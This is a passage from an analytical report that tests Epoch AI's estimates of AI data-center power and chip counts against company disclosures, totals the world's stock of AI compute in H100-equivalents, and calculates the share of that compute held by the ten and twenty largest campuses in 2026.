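Each megawatt therefore supports about 1,200 H100e. At that rate, Microsoft's 636 MW Fairwater campus near Atlanta would have about 763,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) estimates 769,000. The close match is only weak evidence that Epoch's figure is right, because Epoch used the same kind of calculation.

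Abilene is a better test because Crusoe, its developer, has published information on the campus's power and GPU count. For a building with 103 MW, the formula gives about 49,000 chips, and Epoch's figure is about 50,000.

SpaceX, which now owns the company behind Colossus 2, reported in a stock-market filing that the campus's first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power", which works out to 1.91 kW per processor. Epoch takes "compute power" to mean the power of the servers, for which its multiplier predicts 1.84 kW per processor. If SpaceX meant all IT equipment, the prediction would be 2.09 kW, about 9 percent too high. Both predictions are reasonably close to the reported figure.

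Even a published chip count can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200 GPUs, so a report of 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 or 100,000 GPUs. Epoch's researchers have found that people in the industry are usually counting GPUs, but Epoch compares sources before settling on a number.

### Why equal power can mean unequal compute

Most companies do not disclose which chips are in each building. Epoch infers this from its estimates of which chips each company owned at each date, again allowing one quarter between a chip's sale and its first use. For example, it assumes that a Google building that opened in early 2026 holds a mix of two recent TPU generations, and that a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 holds B200s.

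This method could become circular because Epoch bases its estimate of what SpaceXAI owns on its analysis of that company's campuses, and its estimate for Amazon partly on its analysis of Amazon's campuses. Epoch says it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data when it assigns chips to a site.

The chips assigned to a campus make a large difference to its estimated compute. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* (2026) describes a Nebraska campus with the same 237 MW of IT power as Omaha and Council Bluffs (East), but mostly older TPUs. Epoch AI's *Google Lincoln* (2026) describes a smaller campus nearby with only the two newest TPU generations.

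| Campus | Chips that Epoch assumes or reports | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google Papillion | TPU v4, v5e and v5p | 237 | 101,000 | 426 |
| Google Omaha | TPU v5e, v5p, v6e and v7 | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Google Council Bluffs (East) | TPU v5e, v5p, v6e and v7 | 237 | 339,000 | 1,430 |
| Google Lincoln | TPU v6e and v7 | 141 | 198,000 | 1,404 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | Trainium2 | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
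| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Nvidia B200 | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

Three Google campuses have 237 MW each, but the one in Council Bluffs has more than three times Papillion's compute. New Carlisle has 63 percent more power than Fairwater Atlanta but only 6 percent more compute. Replacing an older campus's chips could therefore move it up a ranking by compute without new construction.

Because Epoch infers the chips from the opening date, a wrong date can also mean the wrong chips. At Omaha, the first building added 40,000 H100e when it opened in 2024, while the third, with the same power, added 111,000 in June 2026. Epoch also sometimes revises its estimates. It once credited Omaha with 108,000 H100e for May 2026, but later listed 88,000 for the same date and the same 158 MW.

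### Checking the estimates against known values

Epoch obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and the model was almost exact in both. In other cases Epoch had a different kind of reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from a known number of chips, and the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference. Product specifications suggest that larger errors are possible, because the same cooling unit can remove between half and twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, and some settings, such as fan speed, can't be seen from space.

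The range of 77 to 118 percent probably overstates the model's accuracy. The largest error was initially higher, and Epoch then adjusted the model, partly to fit the reference data. Its estimates for new sites may therefore be less accurate. A further analysis by Epoch suggests that 80 percent of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is about 71 to 140 MW. These figures apply to IT power, and estimating the chips adds more uncertainty.

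Abilene is one of the best-documented AI campuses in the world, but the highest figure for each building's facility power is still 37 percent above the lowest. Epoch has six sources for this figure, including direct reports and results from the cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy value.

Later evidence supported the choice. Oracle announced 618 MW of IT power for six buildings, or 103 MW each, which matches the figure Crusoe had reported. The companies work on the same project and may have taken the number from the same plans, so this is not a fully independent measurement. Oracle's figure also led Epoch AI to cut its projection of the campus's power from 843 to 824 MW in October (*AI data centers updates*, 2026).

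Three kinds of evidence give similar estimates of IT power at Colossus 2. By June 2026, the chips in SpaceX's filing implied 946 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the gas turbines, so the lowest figure is about 10 percent below the highest. Cleanview separately counted 1.3 GW of turbines, which gives about 930 MW when divided by a peak PUE of 1.4.

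The estimated power range for the older Colossus 1 was wide because less information was available. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch's calculations for the site ran from about 200 to 500 MW and describes this as consistent with the published 300 MW, but a range that wide would also be consistent with many other figures.

An estimate can also be wrong because it counts the wrong buildings. Epoch originally included five existing data centers and a tent-like building in Meta's Prometheus campus, a mistake that no satellite image would have revealed. In April 2026 an industry expert who knew the project told Epoch that the five data centers were not the ones Meta had refitted with 129,000 H100s, and that the tent was not for AI. Removing all six buildings cut Epoch's estimate of the campus's planned compute from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

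### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Chip assumptions matter even more in China, where American export controls limit access to Nvidia's best chips and companies use a less predictable mix. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest known Chinese sites. It has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because its roofs have few cooling towers, and modern AI servers need more cooling because they can use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average. Four buildings in the other two zones appeared complete, and they used the cooling model to estimate that these had 286 MW of IT power in total.

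To allow for unused racks, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) multiplies the capacity of those buildings by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger New Area. That reduces 286 MW to about 217 MW, close to the 216 MW that Epoch projects once the fourth building opens in December 2026. The three buildings already running account for 170 MW. Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier than the area's average, and the images can't show which.

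To identify the chips, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales over time and assumed four months between sale and first use. They estimated that the campus has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. One 910C performs at about 0.76 H100e, so the campus has about 81,000 H100e in operation. As a check, they compared the result with Huawei's total sales and found that Horinger would have used about 11 percent of all 910Cs by August, which they considered plausible for a flagship site. However, the check relies on the same sales estimates, so an error in those would affect both the campus's chip count and Huawei's total.

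If Horinger's 170 MW supplied B200s at Fairwater Atlanta's rate per megawatt, the campus would have about 206,000 H100e, or 2.5 times Epoch's estimate. This gap is close to the difference in hardware efficiency that Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculated in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, where Nvidia's GB200 rack does 2.6 times as much arithmetic per watt as Huawei's large 910C system.

The 90 percent interval for Horinger spans almost a factor of four, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. A revision at another Huawei campus shows that such wide intervals are justified. On 6 November 2026, Epoch cut its estimate for Wuhu, in eastern China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch now thought that Wuhu had far fewer 910Cs, and that it also had older 910Bs and about 84,000 of Nvidia's H20s, a chip with reduced computing speed that Nvidia designed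 for China.

The estimate for the campus at Bayin Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, could be revised in a similar way. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 123,000 H100e from 221 MW, assuming that all the chips are 910Cs. The chips' owner is one of Epoch's main clues to their type, but Epoch is unsure who the owner is. In October it changed the listed owner from VNET, a data-center company, to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and marked the change as speculative.

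Errors of this size at these sites make little difference to the ranking of the world's largest campuses. Even the upper end of Horinger's interval is less than a fifth of the compute at Fairwater Atlanta, which ranks fifth in Epoch's database.

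## How much AI compute exists in the world?

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI compute by the end of 2025, and growth since then implies roughly 42 million by the end of September 2026. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each maker has delivered, converts them to H100e and adds them up, because nobody has counted the chips inside the world's data centers. The total depends mainly on company accounts and analysts' reports of what the chips cost.

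### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of the total, so the estimate for Nvidia matters most. The company reports its data-center revenue every quarter, split into "compute" (mainly GPUs and servers) and networking. Compute revenue was $38.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 and $102.3 billion in the next. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of compute revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

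Epoch then divides the revenue among chip generations. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives give clues when they present results. For the quarter ending in January 2025 they reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue, and for the following quarter they put Blackwell at nearly 70 percent of data-center compute revenue. The last step is a division:

chips sold = compute revenue × share of revenue from that chip ÷ average price

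GPU prices are hard to determine because large customers negotiate in private, and because Nvidia sells some GPUs singly and others inside complete servers or racks, which cost more per GPU. Epoch uses prices of $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 sold in 2024, and $33,000 to $42,000 for a Blackwell GPU in a GB200 system.

The chip count depends on the assumed price per chip. Epoch estimates that sales of the H100 and H200 had reached about $126 billion by October 2025. That is 4.2 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or about 5 million at $25,000.

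Nvidia has released enough information to check the result. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted each GPU's two pieces of silicon separately. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Epoch suggests several possible reasons for the gap, including that its model assumes slightly too high a price for Blackwells, but has not settled on one.

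A Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100e, so Huang's figures would add about 1.2 million H100e of Blackwells and remove only 0.3 million H100e of Hoppers. This would raise the world stock at that date by about 5 percent, a small discrepancy for a method that starts from revenue.

### Google's TPUs

Google has owned nearly all TPUs, including those that cloud customers such as Anthropic rent, so TPUs have had no market price. Google buys them from the chip company Broadcom, which handles the physical design and arranges manufacturing, and Epoch estimates how much Google pays.

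Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives have said that custom accelerators, the category that includes TPUs, make up 65 to 70 percent of its AI chip revenue, which would be $8 to $8.5 billion. The other main customer, Meta, disclosed that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024. Subtracting that leaves $7 to $7.5 billion from Google.

Epoch estimates the price per chip by adding up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then allowing for Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps about 60 percent of the price, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. For the TPUv7, Epoch estimates a production cost of $4,600 to $5,500 and a price of about $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50 percent more chips for the same revenue.

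Epoch must also estimate the mix of TPUs Google bought each quarter. At Epoch's median prices, a billion dollars buys about 226,000 H100e of the TPU v6e but only about 77,000 H100e of the older v5p. Google and Broadcom disclose little about this mix, so Epoch relies heavily on conversations with experts.

The amounts have since grown much larger. Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in one quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with 2 million H100e of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* put Google's entire TPU fleet at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million.

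Dividing Broadcom's revenue among its customers is also getting harder. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first chip, so a smaller share of the revenue may now come from TPUs.

### Amazon, AMD and Huawei

Epoch AI has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon, which designs Trainium chips for its own data centers and doesn't publish a quarterly breakdown of their revenue. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch said in a note in its data that it was "relatively confident" the number was above 2 million. On 5 February, Amazon disclosed that 1.4 million had "landed".

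Epoch adopted Amazon's figure. The cut of 1.1 million chips removed about 740,000 H100e, or nearly 4 percent of the world stock.

Epoch had based its estimate of Amazon's total Trainium2 chips partly on its estimates for Amazon's two campuses for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. It estimated that the two campuses held about 1 million of the chips at the end of 2025, then scaled up on the assumption that Amazon had many more elsewhere. If the campus estimates are right, the two sites held nearly three-quarters of all Trainium2 chips, so Amazon's compute was more concentrated than Epoch had assumed.

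Amazon's disclosure also does not show when the chips arrived. Estimates of how many older Trainium and Inferentia chips Amazon installed in 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million. Epoch had left out Trainium3, which Amazon released in December 2025, because there was too little evidence about its volume.

AMD reports revenue from AI GPUs and ordinary server processors as a single figure, so for most quarters Epoch has to estimate the AI GPUs' share. For the second quarter of 2025, it estimated 25 to 40 percent. AMD did disclose that its AI GPUs brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Chip prices are also uncertain. Epoch's price range for one AMD chip, the MI325X, is $10,000 to $20,000.

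Epoch has no revenue model for Huawei and combines other analysts' estimates, which differ widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, the research firm Bernstein 350,000 and Bloomberg about 300,000. The US Commerce Department estimated only 200,000 Ascend chips of all kinds, though it may have counted only those made entirely in China. Epoch chose about 600,000 because SemiAnalysis gave the most detail.

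Epoch's 90 percent interval for Huawei's 2025 sales, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, looks too narrow, because using Bloomberg's count of 910Cs gives a total of only about 300,000.

### Adding up the makers

Epoch AI published its estimates for each chip and quarter in January 2026. The table below totals them through September 2025, with Amazon's figure lowered to fit what Amazon later disclosed.

| Maker | Compute sold by end of September 2025 (million H100e) | Main evidence | Main weakness |
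|---|---:|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10.7 | Reported compute revenue | Average prices |
| Google | 2.8 | Broadcom's revenue | Price and mix of TPUs |
| AMD | 1.0 | Data-center revenue | Share from AI GPUs |
| Amazon | 0.9 | Disclosure of Trainium2 chips | Timing, and other Trainium chips |
| Huawei | 0.6 | Analysts' estimates | Disagreement between analysts |
| Total | 16.0 | | |

The estimates for Amazon and Huawei may be the weakest, but an error in Nvidia's would affect the world total more. If Nvidia's figure were 10 percent too low, the total would be missing about 1.1 million H100e, more than Amazon's or Huawei's entire compute.

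Epoch has since added Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer that reports how many units it sells. Its sales of about 135,000 AI chips in 2024 and 2025 add only around 35,000 H100e.

The chipmakers sold roughly another 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, bringing the total to about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which announced the first version of the data, gives a lower total of more than 15 million. It also estimates that the chips alone would draw more than 10 GW at full load, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers.

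By coincidence, the number of physical chips was also about 20 million. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia made about half of those chips but supplied over 66 percent of the computing capacity.

### Growth in sales and growth in the stock

Several published growth rates for the world's AI compute measure different things. The highest is Epoch AI's estimate that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90 percent interval: 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. Epoch presents this as growth in total available capacity, but it fitted the trend to the compute sold each quarter, which is new capacity.

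Growth also slowed during the period that average covers. Epoch AI found that quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 they have grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

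Growth in the stock depends on how much compute already exists:

growth in the stock over a year = 1 + compute sold during the year ÷ stock at the start

At the start of 2025 the stock was about 6.7 million H100e. Makers sold about 13.3 million during the year, so the stock tripled:

1 + 13.3 ÷ 6.7 ≈ 3.0

Epoch AI estimates that the compute added in 2025 was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024, so the stock grew slightly faster than sales. This can happen after a surge in sales, because the existing stock is still small compared with new purchases. If sales kept growing at a steady rate, the stock would eventually grow at that rate too.

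The latest figure for annual growth in the world's stock of AI compute is 2.6-fold, published by Epoch AI on 18 November 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the compute from Nvidia's chips alone had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an update to the sales database on 24 November 2026, but Epoch's summaries from that autumn give growth rates instead of a new world total. One can estimate the total from those rates. If the 2.6-fold growth covers the year to the end of September 2026, the stock on that date was:

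16 million × 2.6 ≈ 42 million H100e

An estimate from quarterly sales gives a similar figure. Makers sold about 9.3 million H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. If they sold 2.5 times as much in the same quarters of 2026, they added about 23 million to the 20 million that existed at the start of the year, for a total of 43 million. If quarterly sales instead grew steadily from 4 million in the last quarter of 2025, at a rate of 2.5 times a year, the total is 39 million. These calculations all use Epoch's sales data, so their agreement shows only that the published rates are consistent with each other.

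A campus has to grow as fast as the world's total stock of AI compute to keep its share. Without any expansion, a hypothetical campus of one million H100e would have fallen from 5 percent of the compute sold by the end of 2025 to about 2.4 percent of the total nine months later.

### From delivery to operation

A chip counts as sold before it can be used. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Nvidia and Broadcom record revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer. That customer may be a server assembler that still has to ship the servers to a data center, where installation takes additional weeks or months.

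The delay varies. In May 2025, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said installation took about three months, but it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Both figures count only the time after CoreWeave received the hardware.

Nobody publishes an industry-wide average for the delay between a chip's sale and its first use, so Epoch AI gives two scenarios for the end of 2025. If the delay is one quarter, the deployed stock was about 16 million H100e, the amount sold by the end of September. If it is two quarters, the deployed stock was about 12 million H100e, the amount sold by the end of June. The longer delay would raise the hypothetical campus's share of the deployed stock from 6 to 8 percent.

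The delay matters this much because the stock is growing quickly. When the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, a one-quarter delay means the amount sold is 27 percent larger than the amount deployed, and a two-quarter delay means it is 61 percent larger.

Under the same delays, the estimate of 42 million H100e for September 2026 implies that about 39 million would be deployed by early December if the delay is one quarter, and about 31 million if it is two.

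The sites in Epoch AI's database of campuses had 15.7 GW of IT power in late November. If they averaged 900 to 1,200 H100e per megawatt, they held about 14 to 19 million H100e. Epoch estimates that the database covers 46 percent of deployed compute, which would put the world's deployed stock at roughly 31 to 41 million H100e. Epoch used its chip-sales data to estimate the 46 percent, so this range is not independent evidence, but it suggests that Epoch's own total for deployed compute is similar.

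Using a single delay for every maker is also a simplification. Epoch's TPU figures reflect chips that Broadcom has produced, which may not have reached a Google data center. But Amazon's 1.4 million "landed" chips may already have been running when the company announced them. If so, applying a delay to them would understate the deployed stock and overstate a campus's share of it.

### What the total leaves out

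Any AI chip missing from the world total makes the calculated share of the largest campuses too high. The main gap is chips from makers the total doesn't cover. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, though most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's performance. Microsoft has its own Maia chip, and Intel, Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova sell AI chips.

Epoch AI thinks these makers' chips together probably provide less than 10 percent of the world's AI compute, though it has researched most of the makers only briefly. If the chips provided 10 percent and the largest campuses used none of them, a calculated share of 20 percent for those campuses would really be 18 percent.

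Epoch AI's data also leaves out Nvidia chips sold before 2022, Google chips sold before late 2022, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei chips sold before 2024. Epoch considers this gap small because AMD, Amazon and Huawei accounted for less than 10 percent of production in early 2024. But their share is above 20 percent in Epoch's own quarterly estimates, even after the cut to Trainium2.

If AMD, Amazon and Huawei had also made a quarter of the compute sold in 2022 and 2023, the missing chips would add only about 0.5 million H100e, less than 3 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. Nvidia's sales before 2022 are probably a minor omission too, since its chips from 2022 amount to less than 0.3 million H100e.

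Retired chips have the opposite effect, because Epoch doesn't subtract chips that have failed or that owners have switched off. Its total is therefore somewhat too high, and the calculated share of the largest campuses too low. This error is limited because the chips in Epoch's data from before 2024 total only about 1.6 million H100e. If owners had scrapped all of them, the stock at the end of 2025 would have been 8 percent smaller. They make up less than 4 percent of the estimated stock for September 2026.

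Old chips can also stay in service after developers stop using them for frontier training. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A total of only the compute suitable for frontier training would therefore exclude some chips that still work.

Two other choices affect the total slightly. Epoch excludes gaming GPUs, which some people use for small AI projects but are poorly suited to large ones. It also assumes that Nvidia sold none of its L40, a weaker data-center GPU, so it counts L40 revenue as H100 revenue and overestimates the number of H100s. One analyst forecast $2 to $3 billion of L40 sales in 2023, enough to buy about 65,000 to 98,000 H100s at that year's average price.

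Smuggling affects estimates of individual countries' AI compute but not the world total, because Epoch AI counts a chip when its maker sells it, wherever it ends up. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of that country's AI compute.

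## What share of the world's AI compute do the ten and twenty largest campuses hold?

The ten largest known campuses held about 16 percent of the world's deployed AI compute at the end of March 2026, and the twenty largest held about 22 percent. In late November 2026 the shares were roughly 20 and 26 percent. Epoch AI itself has published one similar share, 15 percent for the 13 American campuses in the first version of its database. Those campuses held about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100e that chip makers had delivered by late 2025.

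That 15 percent covers 13 sites, but it is close to a top-ten share because at least two of them had no chips running. Epoch expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to open its first phase in March 2026 and Meta's Hyperion campus to follow in January 2028, so at most 11 campuses supplied the 2.5 million. The total of 15 million includes chips that customers had received but not yet switched on, so the same campuses would have had a somewhat larger share of the compute in operation.

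Epoch usually gives the share of the world's AI compute for its whole database, not for the ten or twenty largest campuses. The sums and percentages below are this report's calculations from Epoch's estimates.

### The ranking on 31 March 2026

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a table of dated compute estimates for 56 campuses, along with an analysis of record-breaking data centers. Epoch also put the world total at 20.2 million H100e on 31 March. That figure counts everything chip makers had sold by the end of 2025, assuming chips start operating three months after they are sold.

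The ranking below uses each campus's latest value dated 31 March or earlier. These values can fall. Colossus 1, for example, dropped from 280,000 H100e in July 2025 to 210,000 in September, then returned to 280,000 in November.

Epoch's table lists the dates on which a campus became the world's largest in separate rows from its other dates. New Carlisle's expansion on 23 March appears only in those rows, and omitting them would put the campus at 470,000 H100e instead of 690,000. The ranking excludes a row called "TEST for cooling quantities" because it repeats the figures for Google's Omaha campus.

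Of the 56 campuses, 31 had chips running on 31 March. These were the twenty largest:

| Rank | Campus | Chip owner | Compute (H100e) | Running share of world stock (%) |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 | 3.4 |
| 2 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 | 5.8 |
| 3 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 | 7.7 |
| 4 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 280,000 | 9.1 |
| 5 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 280,000 | 10.4 |
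| 6 | DayOne Nusajaya | Not known | 280,000 | 11.8 |
| 7 | Abilene | Oracle | 250,000 | 13.1 |
| 8 | Madison Mega Site | Amazon | 210,000 | 14.1 |
| 9 | New Albany | Google | 210,000 | 15.1 |
| 10 | Goodyear | Microsoft | 210,000 | 16.2 |
| 11 | Temple | Meta | 170,000 | 17.0 |
| 12 | Project Osmium | Microsoft | 150,000 | 17.8 |
| 13 | Columbus | Google | 140,000 | 18.5 |
| 14 | Zhangbei | Alibaba | 130,000 | 19.1 |
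| 15 | Denton | CoreWeave | 130,000 | 19.8 |
| 16 | Council Bluffs (East) | Google | 92,000 | 20.2 |
| 17 | Storey County | Google | 89,000 | 20.6 |
| 18 | Lancaster | Google | 87,000 | 21.1 |
| 19 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 | 21.5 |
| 20 | Lake Mariner | Fluidstack | 72,000 | 21.8 |

The two shares follow from the totals:

top-ten share = 3.27 million ÷ 20.2 million ≈ 16 percent

top-twenty share = 4.41 million ÷ 20.2 million ≈ 22 percent

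Epoch's table rounds each value to two significant figures, which could change either share by less than half a percentage point. The assumed delay before chips enter operation matters more. If it were six months, the deployed stock would be about 16 million H100e and the top ten would hold 20 percent of it.

All 31 campuses add up to 4.9 million H100e, but Epoch gives 5.2 million for its database on the same date. The difference is about the size of an expansion at Colossus 2 that Epoch dates to 6 April, so Epoch may have counted it early.

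The day of the snapshot also affects the result, because large campuses grow in jumps. The April expansion doubled Colossus 2 to about 560,000 H100e, and the first part of Fairwater Wisconsin opened on 16 April with 450,000 H100e. With both changes, the top ten would have held about 3.8 million H100e. Their share would have been 18 percent instead of 16, after accounting for two weeks of growth in the world stock.

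The lower half of the ranking is less certain than the top. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* includes only American campuses that have at least roughly 100 MW of IT power at full size. A 100 MW campus could have about 40,000 to 140,000 H100e, depending on its chips. Under this threshold, Epoch could therefore have excluded a campus with more compute than Lake Mariner, which ranks twentieth with 72,000 H100e.

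Later revisions have changed the list. Globaia (2026) published a copy of Epoch's data from early September, in which Alibaba's Zhangbei campus has about 213,000 of Nvidia's slower H20 chips, or only 32,000 H100e. At that size, the campus would not have made the top twenty, and the top-twenty share would have been 21.5 percent.

The September data also includes more campuses that were already running in the spring. Globaia's copy totals 9.1 million H100e for 1 April, nearly twice the June table's total. Part of the gap is artificial, because Globaia interpolates linearly between Epoch's dated readings, so some of a building's chips are counted before it opens. Even so, Epoch's June table missed a lot of operating compute. If any of it was at a large campus, the true top-ten share in March was above 16 percent.

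### The ranking in late November 2026

By late November, according to Epoch AI, the five largest campuses were Colossus 2, Abilene, New Carlisle, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta, with 4.85 million H100e between them. That is more than the top twenty had in March.

Earlier in the month, Epoch AI listed Google's campus at Pryor, Oklahoma, in fifth place with 637,000 H100e. It would be sixth in the later ranking. The next four places require older figures, some of which were still projections when Epoch published them:

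| Rank | Campus | Chip owner | Compute (H100e) | IT power (MW) | Basis for the compute figure |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | Late-November ranking |
| 2 | Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 | Late-November ranking |
| 3 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 | Late-November ranking |
| 4 | Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 | Late-November ranking |
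| 5 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 | Late-November ranking |
| 6 | Pryor (North) | Google | 637,000 | 473 or less | Earlier November ranking |
| 7 | DayOne Nusajaya | Not known | 490,000 | 473 | June projection for October |
| 8 | Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 450,000 | 473 or less | June estimate for April |
| 9 | Council Bluffs (East) | Google | 339,000 | 237 | Epoch's page on the site |
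| 10 | Lake Mariner | Fluidstack | 293,000 | 210 | October update |

These ten campuses have about 7.1 million H100e. The six with November figures account for 5.5 million of that, so most of the total does not depend on the older estimates. If the other four were all as large as Pryor, the top ten would have 8.0 million.

Two campuses are missing from the table because they do not seem to have grown as Epoch projected in June. Epoch expected Amazon's Madison Mega Site, in Mississippi, to reach 510,000 H100e on 18 September. That would take about 650 MW at New Carlisle's ratio of compute to power, but Madison was not among the four campuses above 473 MW in the earlier November ranking. The expansion had probably not finished, so Madison counts here at its previous 210,000 H100e.

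The other is QTS Cedar Rapids, in Iowa. In June Epoch AI expected it to open in mid-November with 990,000 H100e, which would have put it third. It is not among the five largest by compute or by power, so it either opened smaller than expected or had not opened. On 30 October Epoch cut its projection for the finished campus from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e after deciding it would have a different mix of chips. If the first part opened in November, the campus could belong in the lower half of the top ten.

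Prometheus has moved in and out of the top five. Epoch estimated its capacity at 760,000 H100e for late May and expected it to pass a million in October. Earlier in November it was below Pryor's 637,000, and a few weeks later it was back in fourth place with 770,000. New buildings could explain the later rise, but Meta would not have removed and replaced that many chips, so at least some of the movement comes from changes in Epoch's estimates.

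The world total for this date has to come from the database's coverage, which Epoch AI put at 46 percent on 3 December. Epoch does not state the database's total in H100e, but Globaia's copy provides a ratio of compute to power. On 1 September the 86 campuses had 13.94 million H100e and 13,257 MW of IT power, or about 1,050 H100e per megawatt. By late November there were 99 campuses with 15.7 GW:

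15,700 MW × 1,050 H100e per MW ≈ 16.5 million H100e

16.5 million ÷ 0.46 ≈ 36 million H100e

A total of 36 million makes the top-ten share 20 percent. The higher estimate of 39 million, from chip sales, makes it 18 percent.

The top twenty are harder to list because Epoch's public summaries include only the largest campuses. On the latest figures available for each site, Colossus 1 comes next with 280,000 H100e, followed by Goodnight and Denton, both in Texas, with 250,000 each. Google's Columbus campus has 220,000. Madison, Temple, New Albany and Goodyear have 210,000 each, and two Meta campuses, Jeffersonville and Rosemount, have 200,000 each. Google's campuses in Omaha and Lincoln are one or two thousand H100e short of the top twenty.

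Adding the ten campuses from Colossus 1 to Rosemount brings the top twenty to 9.3 million H100e, or 26 percent of 36 million. This is more likely to be too low than too high. Epoch has added more than 40 campuses since June, and some may be large enough to make the top twenty. Its figures for several Google campuses have also risen sharply. In June it expected Council Bluffs (East) to have 160,000 H100e that month, less than half the campus's current figure, so the June numbers for Columbus and New Albany may be out of date too.

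The two snapshots come from different versions of the database, so the rise from 16 to 20 percent is not a reliable measure of growing concentration.

The top-ten share would rise only from 20 to 21 percent if Epoch grouped Google's sites into campuses as SemiAnalysis did in the ranking that Data Center Richness described. Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs (East) would form one campus of about 640,000 H100e. Columbus and New Albany would form another of about 430,000, which would replace Lake Mariner in the top ten.

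### The same campuses by IT power

The late-November order by IT power is Colossus 2 (1,246 MW), New Carlisle (1,037 MW), Abilene (824 MW), Prometheus (676 MW) and Fairwater Atlanta (636 MW). The same five lead both rankings, with only New Carlisle and Abilene swapping places. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, though a campus's average draw is lower than its capacity.

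DayOne Nusajaya, in the Malaysian state of Johor, probably ranks sixth by power, with 473 MW. It is the only campus outside the United States known to rank near the top by power or compute. Pryor has about 30 percent more compute than Nusajaya but no more power.

Estimating the top-ten share by power requires a few more assumptions. The top six campuses together have 4.9 GW. None of the next four should have more than Nusajaya's 473 MW, and at least four others have 221 MW or more: Google's Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs (East), and Bayin Ulanqab in China. The top ten therefore have between 5.8 and 6.8 GW.

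Epoch estimates what share of the world's AI compute its database covers, but not what share of the power. If the database also covers 46 percent of the world's AI power, the world total is about 34 GW, and the ten largest campuses have 17 to 20 percent of it. Their real share is lower if the missing campuses have older chips, which use more power for the same compute and would raise the total.

### How quickly campuses get smaller

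In March the largest campus, New Carlisle, had 3.4 percent of the world's deployed compute, about three times as much as the tenth largest campus and almost ten times as much as the twentieth. In November the largest was Colossus 2, with about 4 percent, five times as much as the tenth and about seven times as much as the twentieth.

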